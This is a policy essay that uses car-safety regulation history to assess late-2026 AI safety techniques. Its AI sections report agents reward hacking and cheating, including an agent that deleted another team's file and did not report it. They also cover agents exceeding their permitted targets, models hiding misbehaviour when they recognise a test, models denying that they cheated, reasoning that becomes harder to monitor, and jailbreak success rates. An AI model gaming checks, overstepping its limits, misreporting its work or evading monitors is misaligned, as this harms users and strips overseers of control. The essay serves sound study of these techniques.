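Today's systems often work much better than the pledge required, partly because of safety ratings. IIHS and NHTSA both publish ratings, and NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program gives cars up to five stars. A carmaker can legally sell a car with a poor rating, but Claims Journal (2025) reports that carmakers covet five stars because many buyers consider the ratings.

The braking test in the pledge came from an existing IIHS rating. IIHS then made its ratings harder by adding a pedestrian test in 2019, which it later extended to night-time. In 2024 it replaced the original test with one that uses higher speeds and adds a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets.

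NHTSA (2024) cites IIHS tests in which a car approached a stationary one at about 43 miles an hour. The share of tested vehicles that avoided a collision in every run rose from 10% for 2023 models to 56% for 2024 models. No law required this, though carmakers had known since 2021 that a federal standard was coming. Differences in which vehicles IIHS tested may also explain part of the rise.

NHTSA was slower to update its own ratings. It had planned to rate pedestrian braking, blind-spot systems and lane-keeping from the 2026 model year, and to make its existing braking test stricter. Shepardson reported for Reuters in September 2025 that the agency had postponed these changes to the 2027 model year. A group representing nearly all the major carmakers had complained that NHTSA had not published its procedures for testing how well a car protects a pedestrian it hits.

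The complaint was fair, because engineers cannot design a car for a test they have not seen. But Kelley Blue Book's *Government Will Delay New Car Safety Rules* lists the other tests that NHTSA postponed along with the pedestrian crash test, including one of whether the braking systems carmakers advertise work. Missing paperwork for one test therefore delayed information about several other techniques. NHTSA could have introduced each rating when the procedure for it was ready.

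In May 2026 the agency proposed expanding the programme again, to rate automatic brakes that stop a reversing car from hitting a pedestrian. It later granted the carmakers' request to give the public 30 more days to comment (NHTSA, 2026).

### What the 2024 rule requires

In 2021 Congress ordered the Transportation Department to require automatic braking on all new passenger vehicles but let the department decide how well the systems had to work. NHTSA issued the rule in May 2024 and set a much higher standard than the pledge had.

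| | 2016 pledge | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | 95% of each company's vehicles up to 10,000 pounds | All new ones up to 10,000 pounds |
| Test with a vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid any contact at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Avoid hitting a test dummy, in daylight and darkness |
| Speeds at which the brakes must operate | Only those in the tests | Up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians |
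| Deadline | 2023 for lighter vehicles, 2026 for the rest | September 2029, or 2030 for small manufacturers |

The rule also includes two tests of whether the system brakes when there is no danger, and requires the system to warn the driver if it stops working properly.

NHTSA acknowledged that the rule was technology-forcing. When it tested 2023 models, only one vehicle could avoid contact at every speed in every scenario, and it still hit the target in some runs of the hardest test. The agency pointed out that this vehicle cost less than the market average and that its makers had not designed it to meet the new standard.

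In June 2024 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, asked NHTSA to reconsider. Toyota, Volkswagen and a small sports-car maker sent their own petitions. They wanted the agency to allow contact at very low speeds and to let a car pass if it succeeded in, say, five of seven runs. The second request matters because a car that avoids the target 95% of the time has only about a 36% chance of getting through 20 runs without touching it, so engineers have to aim well above the required level. Truck makers had faced a similar problem with the 1975 brake test.

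The Alliance also objected that the test results proved little because automakers had designed the vehicles only to meet the 2016 pledge. NHTSA thought this supported the rule, since a car that nearly passed without being designed to should be able to pass with five years' work. If the Alliance was right about the designs, automakers had treated the pledge's low minimum standard as their design target.

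NHTSA rejected most of the requests in November 2024. John Bozzella, the Alliance's president, called this "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and make vehicles more expensive. The Alliance sued in January 2025. Carrier Management (2025) quotes the group's claim that the rule was "practically impossible with available technology".

### Two more years

Three days after the lawsuit, the new Trump administration told agencies to review recent rules. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) delayed the November amendments until 20 March 2025 but did not change the 2029 deadline. The court then paused the case at the government's request, and it was still paused in April 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

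On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031, with an extra year for small manufacturers. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, says in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In early tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in poor light. Despite the headline, the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

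Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance that includes consumer groups and insurers, calls the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). The group notes that the industry already had more than five years to comply and that 90% of new cars have some form of automatic braking. The group also finds it odd that the same department wants to speed up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

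The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of those systems may do little more than the pledge required. NHTSA's test results are better evidence that the full standard is still difficult. Rushing is also risky, because a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason can cause the kind of crash the system is meant to prevent. But the tests were of 2025 models, and carmakers still had almost three years to improve their systems.

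The agency could have kept the 2029 deadline for part of the standard. For example, it could have required every car to avoid other vehicles at up to 45 miles an hour and pedestrians in daylight, and postponed only the tests at higher speeds and in the dark. The EPA did something similar in 1973, when it postponed the original exhaust limits but set weaker interim ones that got converters onto most new cars. The current proposal postpones the whole standard, as NHTSA repeatedly did with airbags.

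### The cost of the delay in lives

In 2024 NHTSA projected that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. We can use that figure to estimate roughly how many lives would be lost by waiting two more years.

Suppose cars last 15 years, so that each model year makes up a fifteenth of the cars on the road. If the rule saves 360 lives a year once every car complies, each model year accounts for 24 of them. Over the 15 years a model year is in use, its compliance saves 24 × 15 = 360 lives. The total would be the same if cars lasted 12 years or 20, because the lifespan cancels out.

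A two-year delay affects two model years. If *c* is the share of those cars that would meet the standard anyway, then

lives lost = 2 × 360 × (1 − *c*).

| Share that would comply anyway | Lives lost over the cars' lifetimes |
|---|---|
| None | 720 |
| 25% | 540 |
| 50% | 360 |
| 75% | 180 |
| 90% | 72 |

Nobody knows the right share to assume. The 56% of 2024 models that avoided a stationary car at 43 miles an hour had not passed tests at 62 or with pedestrians in the dark, so the share that met the full standard was probably far lower. But systems were improving quickly, and the cars would not go on sale until 2029. At 50%, the delay would lead to about 360 additional deaths. Harris and colleagues also give the agency's estimate of 24,000 injuries prevented each year, and the same calculation gives about 24,000 additional injuries.

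The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The figure of 360 is the yearly saving once every car on the road complies, and does not include lives that existing systems already save.
- Car sales, the distance people drive and the danger of the roads stay roughly constant.
- Carmakers would have met the 2029 deadline and will meet the new one.
- Cars that meet the standard by choice are as likely to be in a crash as the others, and provide the full benefit.
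- Cars that fall short provide none of the extra benefit.
- The new systems work as well as NHTSA expects, and its figure already allows for any deaths they cause by braking unexpectedly.

The assumption about cars that fall short makes the loss look too big, because a car that avoids a collision at 55 miles an hour but not at 62 would still prevent many of the deaths. But NHTSA described 360 as a minimum, so the loss could also be larger. The assumption about meeting the deadline is the most disputed, because a carmaker that could not comply in 2029 would have had to stop selling some models, and people would have kept older and probably less safe cars for longer.

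The delay would save lives overall if it prevented more than 360 deaths from unexpected braking. NHTSA is asking for data on this danger and should have it before making a final decision.

Even a loss of 360 lives would be almost impossible to see in the statistics. Once both model years were on the road, it would come to about 24 deaths a year, in a country where 39,254 people died in vehicle crashes in 2024. Most of these deaths would happen after the new deadline had passed. The harm from a late AI rule might not continue for so long after the rule took effect, because a developer can add a filter to its chatbot for every user at once, though it cannot do the same for copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

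### What carmakers did without a rule

Carmakers adopted both techniques fairly quickly when they could already build them and the cost was tolerable. Automatic braking also had a simple test to meet, and carmakers improved their systems as IIHS made its tests harder. Years of ordinary driving gave researchers evidence they could not have gotten in a laboratory. If a government had required the first braking systems to avoid every crash at 62 miles an hour, it might have kept useful but imperfect systems off the road.

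The pledge dealt with laggards better than voluntary adoption usually does. It gave each company a percentage of vehicles to equip, a deadline and a minimum performance level, and Stellantis reported its final figure in a public government file. Few of the AI companies' pledges are this easy to check. But the pledge let a carmaker leave the system off one vehicle in twenty. It also set no separate target for heavier vehicles, so a company that sold mostly lighter ones could have left many of its largest pickups without automatic braking and still met the pledge.

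IIHS points out that those large vehicles are a particular danger to other people on the road, yet the pledge gave carmakers three more years to put automatic braking in them than in ordinary cars. The pledge also required nothing for pedestrians, who have no say in which car the driver buys. Ratings later encouraged carmakers to protect pedestrians, but a rating works only if buyers care about that part of the score. People outside the car therefore had the most to gain from a binding rule. Similarly, people other than the user would have the most to gain from a rule requiring a filter that stops a chatbot from helping someone make a weapon.

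## How mature alignment and monitoring techniques are in late 2026

The case for a government requiring such a filter today depends on how well filters work, and the same is true of the other six techniques a law on frontier models might apply to. The seven maturity tests cover effect in real use, reliability, side effects, outside checks, cost, supply, and whether a technique still works once regulators judge firms by it. No technique passes all seven in late 2026, but several pass enough to support some kind of rule.

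Researchers rarely check each other's safety results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. The sample is small and was coded by one person, but even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is only 28%. Navaie also points out that safety research is unusually hard because it has to show that a system won't do something, while most AI research only has to show that a system can.

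### Training for intended behaviour

Training already prevents most everyday harms. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of answers from GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its earlier models, would comply with its harassment policy without any other safeguard. About 47 in every 100,000 answers would violate the policy, a rate that may be tolerable for harassment but would not be for help with a pathogen.

Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks using software tools, are harder to train. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced that the new model did so 0% of the time.

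That is a large improvement, but a score of zero doesn't rule out occasional misbehavior. A model that misbehaved in 1% of cases would have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, says more generally that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

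### Gray Swan's cheating scores

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. The benchmark tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

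| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). It also lists open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst of the 20 tested.

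The gap is decent evidence that a modest minimum standard is feasible. Three companies each have a model that cheats in 8% of runs or fewer, so a 10% limit would require only what several developers can already do. Google's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which suggests that a bad score often depends on when a company built the model and how much it worked on reducing cheating, rather than on a lack of know-how.

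A strict limit is much harder to justify. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so 0.8% could mean that a model never cheated in 24 of them and cheated one time in five in the other. If a hospital wanted to use the model for work resembling that one scenario, the average would badly understate the risk of cheating.

An agent's score may also change when it works with other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and when an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that runs agents in teams could therefore see a much higher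 rate of cheating than the tracker's figure for the same model.

GPT-6.2 Astra has the best score on the tracker but not the best reputation. In the blog review *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the model "seems pretty misaligned" and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one reviewer's impression, but if it is right, the model could do well on an automated test and still do things its users do not want.

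Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. That would help the score stay meaningful if a law relied on it, but it also means nobody else can repeat the test. Before a legislature writes a limit on cheating into law, a second evaluator should write its own scenarios and check whether the models rank in roughly the same order.

### Using AI to find better training methods

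Training methods may mature quickly because AI systems can now search for them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures in small open models, with 2 billion to 7 billion adjustable numbers each. The failures were:

- agreeing with a user's mistaken belief
- giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals
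- obeying instructions hidden in data
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking
- hiding uncertainty

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model with it for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. For each benchmark, the score was

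share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks. A geometric mean is zero if any of its parts is zero, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, compared with 53% under an ordinary average. This made it hard for the agents to succeed by fixing only the easiest version of a problem.

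For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced misbehaviour in almost all of a separate set of audits, in which an AI system held difficult conversations with the model.

For seven of the failures, 28 safety researchers also contributed ideas, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150. But the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

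When the agents trained a model against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. A law that set a pass mark on one public benchmark might therefore produce models that pass it but otherwise behave much as before.

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a much more capable model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The method needed only about 2,400 training examples.

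All of this depends on a good measure of the failure. A new or rare failure may not have a benchmark, and some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements persist after heavy further training on other tasks. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

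*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse possibility, in which automated research looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. The developer would then be confident in a model it had failed to align.

So far, AI mostly can't tell good safety research from bad. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected experienced researchers' opinions of AI-written research proposals and kept 92 pairs in which the researchers strongly preferred one proposal. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Nearly all the models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of agents.

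With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the models against each other. The researchers also found the task hard. Baig and colleagues estimate that they agreed only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Automated research will probably improve techniques for well-measured failures first and may do little for the ones that experts can't yet judge.

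### When a model recognises a test

Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), of Apollo Research and OpenAI, write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much it could matter. Suppose a model recognises a share *q* of its tests and never misbehaves in those. In the rest it misbehaves at a rate *r*, the same as in real use. Testers will then find

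measured rate = (1 − *q*) × *r*.

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of its tests, a measured misbehaviour rate of 1% means a real rate of 5%. If it recognises all of them, the measured rate is zero whatever the real rate is. Tests could also overstate the real rate, because a model that thinks a task is an exercise might break a rule it would follow on a real system.

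Researchers have begun to measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, Anthropic found that in up to 80% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5's output mentioned that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns that seemed linked to this recognition, the mentions fell to between 0% and 40% of cases, and the model's rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Suppressing those patterns may have disturbed the model in other ways, so reduced recognition might not explain the whole increase. The site also reports that Apollo Research could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment because the model was so aware of being tested.

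Models seem less able to detect tests built from real use, and Longterm Wiki describes "far lower" awareness of being tested in OpenAI's tests of this kind. But the most realistic tests are also the hardest for outsiders to repeat, because usually only the developer has records of real use, and those records contain its customers' private information.

This problem affects training most, because nearly all the evidence that training works comes from how models behave in tests. It matters less for a filter that runs as a separate program and blocks the same request regardless of how the main model interprets it.

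### Tests for dangerous abilities

Ability tests are better at finding a danger than at ruling one out. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside evaluation, gives the model a score of about 61% on a test of practical virology, compared with 21.6% for human experts. This is strong evidence that the model knows a great deal, but not of how much it would help an attacker, who would also need a laboratory and some skill. The score excludes questions the model refused to answer, so it measures what the model can do rather than what an ordinary user can get from it.

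A low score is weaker evidence, because it may only reflect poor elicitation. If the law restricts models that score above some threshold, the developer also has a reason not to try very hard at elicitation.

Cheating can also distort test results, because a model that finds the answer somewhere off-limits may get credit for a skill it lacks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five frontier models a set of cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. AISI used an AI monitor to find the cheating and calls its figures lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar warning about its own search for cheating in past test results.

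Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, said in 2025 that these tests were "not on track" for the role people expected of them. Third-party testing has at least become fairly easy to get. SecureBio, AISI, METR and Apollo Research have all tested frontier models.

A company may also release a model despite a high score. Forkast, a news site, reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework, which means it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI still released it, starting with selected customers. Lawmakers could be reasonably confident in requiring outside testing before a model's release, along with publication of the testing methods, but treating a low score as proof that a model is safe would be much riskier.

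### Input and output filters

A filter's effect is unusually easy to measure because testers can switch it off and see what changes. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra this way with requests for help evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders. An early version with its biology filters off refused only 2.1% of these requests. Every version with the full production safeguards refused all of them, which suggests that the filters provided almost all of the early version's protection.

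The results are less reassuring when people try hard to jailbreak the models. Gray Swan measures the chance that a single attempt will get a model to help with a chemical or biological weapon.

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If an attacker makes *n* independent attempts, each with a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance passes one half after 50 attempts when *p* is 1.4%, and after 11 when *p* is 6.2%. Real attempts are not independent. The attacker can learn from each failure, but the developer can also notice the pattern and close the account. A regulator concerned about determined attackers would have to assess how quickly a developer detects them and closes their accounts, as well as the filter.

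Gray Swan also holds public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models. In the one that ended in late November 2026, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest to break, and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. In an earlier competition, which Gray Swan (2025) ran with AISI, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The competitions had different targets, so we can't use these figures to judge whether safeguards have improved.

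They do give an idea of what a performance standard could require. A limit of one success in 100,000 attempts would be far out of reach, since even 0.3% is 300 times higher. Testers would also need about 300,000 failed attempts in a row to show with 95% confidence that a model met it. Some leading developers could already meet a limit of 5% on a single attempt, and testers could check it with a few hundred attempts.

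The main side effect is refusing people with good reasons to ask. SecureBio's BioTIER test checks whether a model refuses hazardous biology questions and answers harmless ones. A performance standard would need to limit both kinds of error, because otherwise a filter that blocks every question about viruses would get a perfect score.

Developers can build filters or buy them, so requiring them need not create a monopoly. But a filter protects only the copies of a model that the developer runs, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it without one. SecureBio says developers may also turn filters off for trusted customers, so it wants the model itself to refuse dangerous requests too.

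### Reading a model's written reasoning

In mid-2026, written reasoning was still an excellent source of evidence about misbehaviour. The Decoder reports that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote down its concerns about a prohibited action and carried it out anyway. An agent in Chen and colleagues' study explained its repeated submissions by writing that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A fairly simple monitor can detect misbehaviour from text like this.

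In September, chain-of-thought monitoring became less useful on one of the most capable models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, which reports "a substantial decrease" compared with earlier models in how much a monitor can learn from the model's chain of thought. According to Forkast, Astra uses a new design called recurrent depth, which leaves a less legible record of how the model reached its answer. Astra also scored 60.9% on a measure of how far a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

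OpenAI found that models of this class could evade its monitors when testers told them to. It says Astra is still less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. A model that misbehaves less often but is harder to catch could be safer or more dangerous overall, depending on how serious the remaining cases are. AISI has warned that the harm from cheating could grow even if models cheat no more often, because more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect.

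Suppose a law passed in August 2026 had required every developer to run a monitor on its models' written reasoning. Within weeks, OpenAI could have been complying in full while learning much less from its monitor than before. A stricter law might have prevented that by requiring developers to keep the reasoning legible. But it would also have ruled out designs like Astra's, and developers would have lost whatever performance those designs add. That loss could be much greater than the cost of running the monitor.

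Developers can already measure how informative a model's reasoning is, and OpenAI also had AISI evaluate this for Astra. A law could require every large developer to publish such a measurement for each new model and explain any sharp fall. This would give legislators some warning if the technique was failing, without requiring anyone to rely on it.

### Examining internal workings

If written reasoning becomes less informative, developers will have more need to examine a model's internal computations, but this technique is the least ready of the seven. The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested that ordinary tests had missed some misbehaviour. The technique is therefore useful for research, but it is still far from providing a monitor with a known rate of false alarms.

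It has also helped with training. To make a small model resist jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues' agents combined ordinary safety training with edits to a pattern in its computations that affects whether it refuses requests. They could do this because the model was open, and few outsiders could repeat the work on a closed one.

A detector may also fail on the next version of a model, so nobody should require a technique like this yet. A law could still help the technique mature by giving qualified researchers access to closed models.

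### Outside audits

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is a good case for outside audits because the auditor found a problem and the developer fixed it. SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October 2026 and reported its early findings four days later, including the low refusal rate with the filters off. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in the same test. On 6 November, SecureBio received updated versions, one of which refused every request with the filters off. It delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

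The audit took less than three weeks and, as far as we know, delayed nothing, so time need not be a serious objection. OpenAI offered advice on getting the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods and checked its work against a published standard for independent assessments.

We can't tell from the audit how general the repair was. OpenAI knew which requests had failed, and a developer can train a model to refuse those requests without making it much more careful about similar ones. An auditor could check for this by withholding some tests until after the repair. A law that relied on audits should probably require this, because developers will have more reason to make narrow repairs when an audit can delay a release.

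Audits also have the weaknesses of the tests that auditors use, as Apollo's difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6 shows. SecureBio looked only at biology, so its report doesn't cover whether the model would break into a computer system. Most public data on model safety still comes from developers' own evaluations, according to InternetUA. There seem to be enough auditors for a handful of frontier developers, but perhaps not for every company that adapts their models.

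### Incident reporting

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is one of two public collections that give an idea of what incident reports could contain. It covers cases in which agents went beyond their instructions or misled people, 18 of which came from METR's own tests. In 25 cases the agent did both, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. But no agent disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had used it.

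METR's cases show that some developers and users are missing incidents they could catch, which supports requiring developers to monitor their agents now with the tools they already have. But the collection includes only incidents that somebody noticed. This weakens the argument, because the cases can't show how much a good monitor would still miss.

The other collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, is much larger but much less reliable. It gathers 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which an AI model sorted and nobody has verified. About 41% describe no real damage, 17% describe damage that was costly to repair, and 3.4% (121 reports) describe harm that was critical or impossible to undo.

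We can't work out how often agents cause harm from either collection, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. A reporting law could easily fix this by requiring developers to report how much their agents were used as well as what went wrong. Getting complete reports would be harder. A company that looks carefully for incidents will report more of them than one that doesn't, so if a regulator punished companies for high numbers, they would soon report fewer incidents.

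### What each technique could support

The last two columns of the table are the author's judgement. The evidence column reports findings from the sources.

| Technique | Strongest evidence | Main gap (author's judgement) | Rule it could support today (author's judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for intended behaviour | Gray Swan found cheating in 0.8% of runs for the best model and Faisal reports 62.8% for the worst; Chen and colleagues reduced ten failures in small models | Models may behave better in tests than in real use | Performance: a loose limit on cheating, once a second evaluator has confirmed the ranking |
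| Tests for dangerous abilities | SecureBio measured about 61% on a virology test, against 21.6% for experts | A low score does not show that a model is safe | Process: outside testing before release |
| Input and output filters | SecureBio saw 2.1% of requests refused with biology filters off and 100% with production safeguards | Persistent attackers still get through, and open models can run without filters | Performance: limits on successful attacks and on refusals of harmless requests |
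| Reading written reasoning | The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote down its concerns before breaking a rule | A new model design can make the technique much less useful | Disclosure: publish how informative each model's reasoning is |
| Examining internal workings | Longterm Wiki reports misbehaviour rising from 0% to between 1% and 9% when researchers suppressed signs of test recognition | Error rates in real use are unknown, and outsiders lack access | None |
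| Outside audits | SecureBio found a weakness that OpenAI fixed before release | Repairs may cover only the cases the auditor reported | Process: access for auditors, with some tests held back |
| Incident reporting | METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident it collected | Nobody can report an incident that nobody noticed | Disclosure: report incidents along with how much people used the system |

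## Which mistake costs more

Few AI safety techniques are mature enough to require without some risk of acting too soon, so a legislator has to compare that risk with the harm from waiting. A federal appeals court in Washington had to make this comparison in 1973, when carmakers asked for more time to meet the exhaust limits Congress had set for 1975 models.

### The carmakers ask for another year

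The law allowed William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, to suspend the 1975 limits for one year if the technology was not available. He refused in May 1972, and Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and the truck maker International Harvester took him to court. According to the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), carmakers and catalyst suppliers had tested about 500 cars. Only one met the limits, and none had run the 50,000 miles over which a car had to meet them.

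The National Academy of Sciences had studied the question at Congress's request and found that the technology was "not available at this time". It also thought that the larger manufacturers might manage if owners could replace the catalyst, officials averaged emissions across cars, and petrol stations sold fuel with very little lead.

Ruckelshaus relied on a prediction. His staff estimated a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a factor for wear. For Ford they used a factor of about 0.8, which implied that the controls would improve with age, while the Academy used 2.5. General Motors had done little testing of the most promising catalyst, so the staff took the untreated exhaust of a GM car and assumed that catalysts tested mainly on Fords would clean it equally well.

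George Allen, an EPA official, had explained at a hearing why wrongly refusing the delay seemed safer than wrongly granting it: "You can correct the one; you probably can't correct the other." If the agency refused and nobody could meet the limits, it could relax them later. If it granted the delay and the technology turned out to work, the chance to use it in 1975 would be gone.

The judges thought this underestimated the harm of a late correction. Ford, which seemed to be ahead of General Motors, would have to prepare its factories for controls that made cars more expensive and less pleasant to drive. If the agency then relaxed the limits to suit the slowest company, Ford would have lost money by preparing to meet them. A developer that slowed its product with a demanding AI monitor could suffer the same way if a regulator later excused its rivals.

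Jobs were also at risk if carmakers could produce only a limited number of compliant cars. The harm from a year's delay looked small by comparison, because 1974 cars already emitted 80% less hydrocarbon and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled ones. The judges even thought strict limits might increase pollution for a while if drivers disliked the new models and kept their old cars.

The judges concluded that wrongly refusing a delay was the worse mistake, which influenced what each side had to prove. Because the carmakers had the test data, they had to go first and show that the technology was more likely than not unavailable. They did so with their tests. Ruckelshaus then had to show that his prediction was reliable, but the court found too many unexplained assumptions in it. The judges gave him 60 days to reconsider but did not order a delay. Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with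 the result but doubted that judges could assess the statistics. He would have required the EPA to let the companies challenge its methods before it decided.

Ruckelshaus granted the delay in April 1973. His ruling (U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency*, 1973) set interim limits for the whole country and stricter ones for California. The California limits would require catalytic converters on about a tenth of the nation's new cars. By then, three of the six cars in General Motors' latest test fleet had met the original limits at 50,000 miles, and he thought models making up 66% of sales would almost certainly pass. He worried more about manufacturing, since nobody had mass-produced these converters. A supplier of converter parts had strongly echoed the carmakers' warnings, even though it stood to gain from an earlier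 date.

The court reasoned carefully, but it weighed the harm of only one year's delay. The judges insisted that they were not supporting further suspensions, but Congress and the EPA later postponed the original limits for several more years. A regulator comparing the two mistakes should include the chance that one delay leads to another.

### A simple model

Suppose a technique works with probability *p*. If the government waits *T* years for evidence, it will then require the technique if the evidence is good and otherwise never require it. If the government requires the technique now, the rule saves *b* a year for those *T* years if the technique works, and costs *f* a year for the *k* years until repeal if it doesn't.

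The expected gain from acting now is *pbT*, and the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*fk*. Requiring the technique now is therefore better when

*p*/(1 − *p*) > *fk*/(*bT*).

Suppose *b* is $10 million, *f* is $4 million and *T* is three years. If repeal takes three years, the right-hand side is 12/30, or 0.4, so *p* must exceed about 0.29. If repeal takes 12 years, the right-hand side is 48/30, or 1.6, so *p* must exceed about 0.62. A legislator who thinks the technique has an even chance of working should therefore require it if repeal takes three years, but wait if repeal takes 12.

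The table gives the lowest probability that would justify acting now, with the same *b* and *f*.

| Years until repeal if it fails | Evidence arrives in 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

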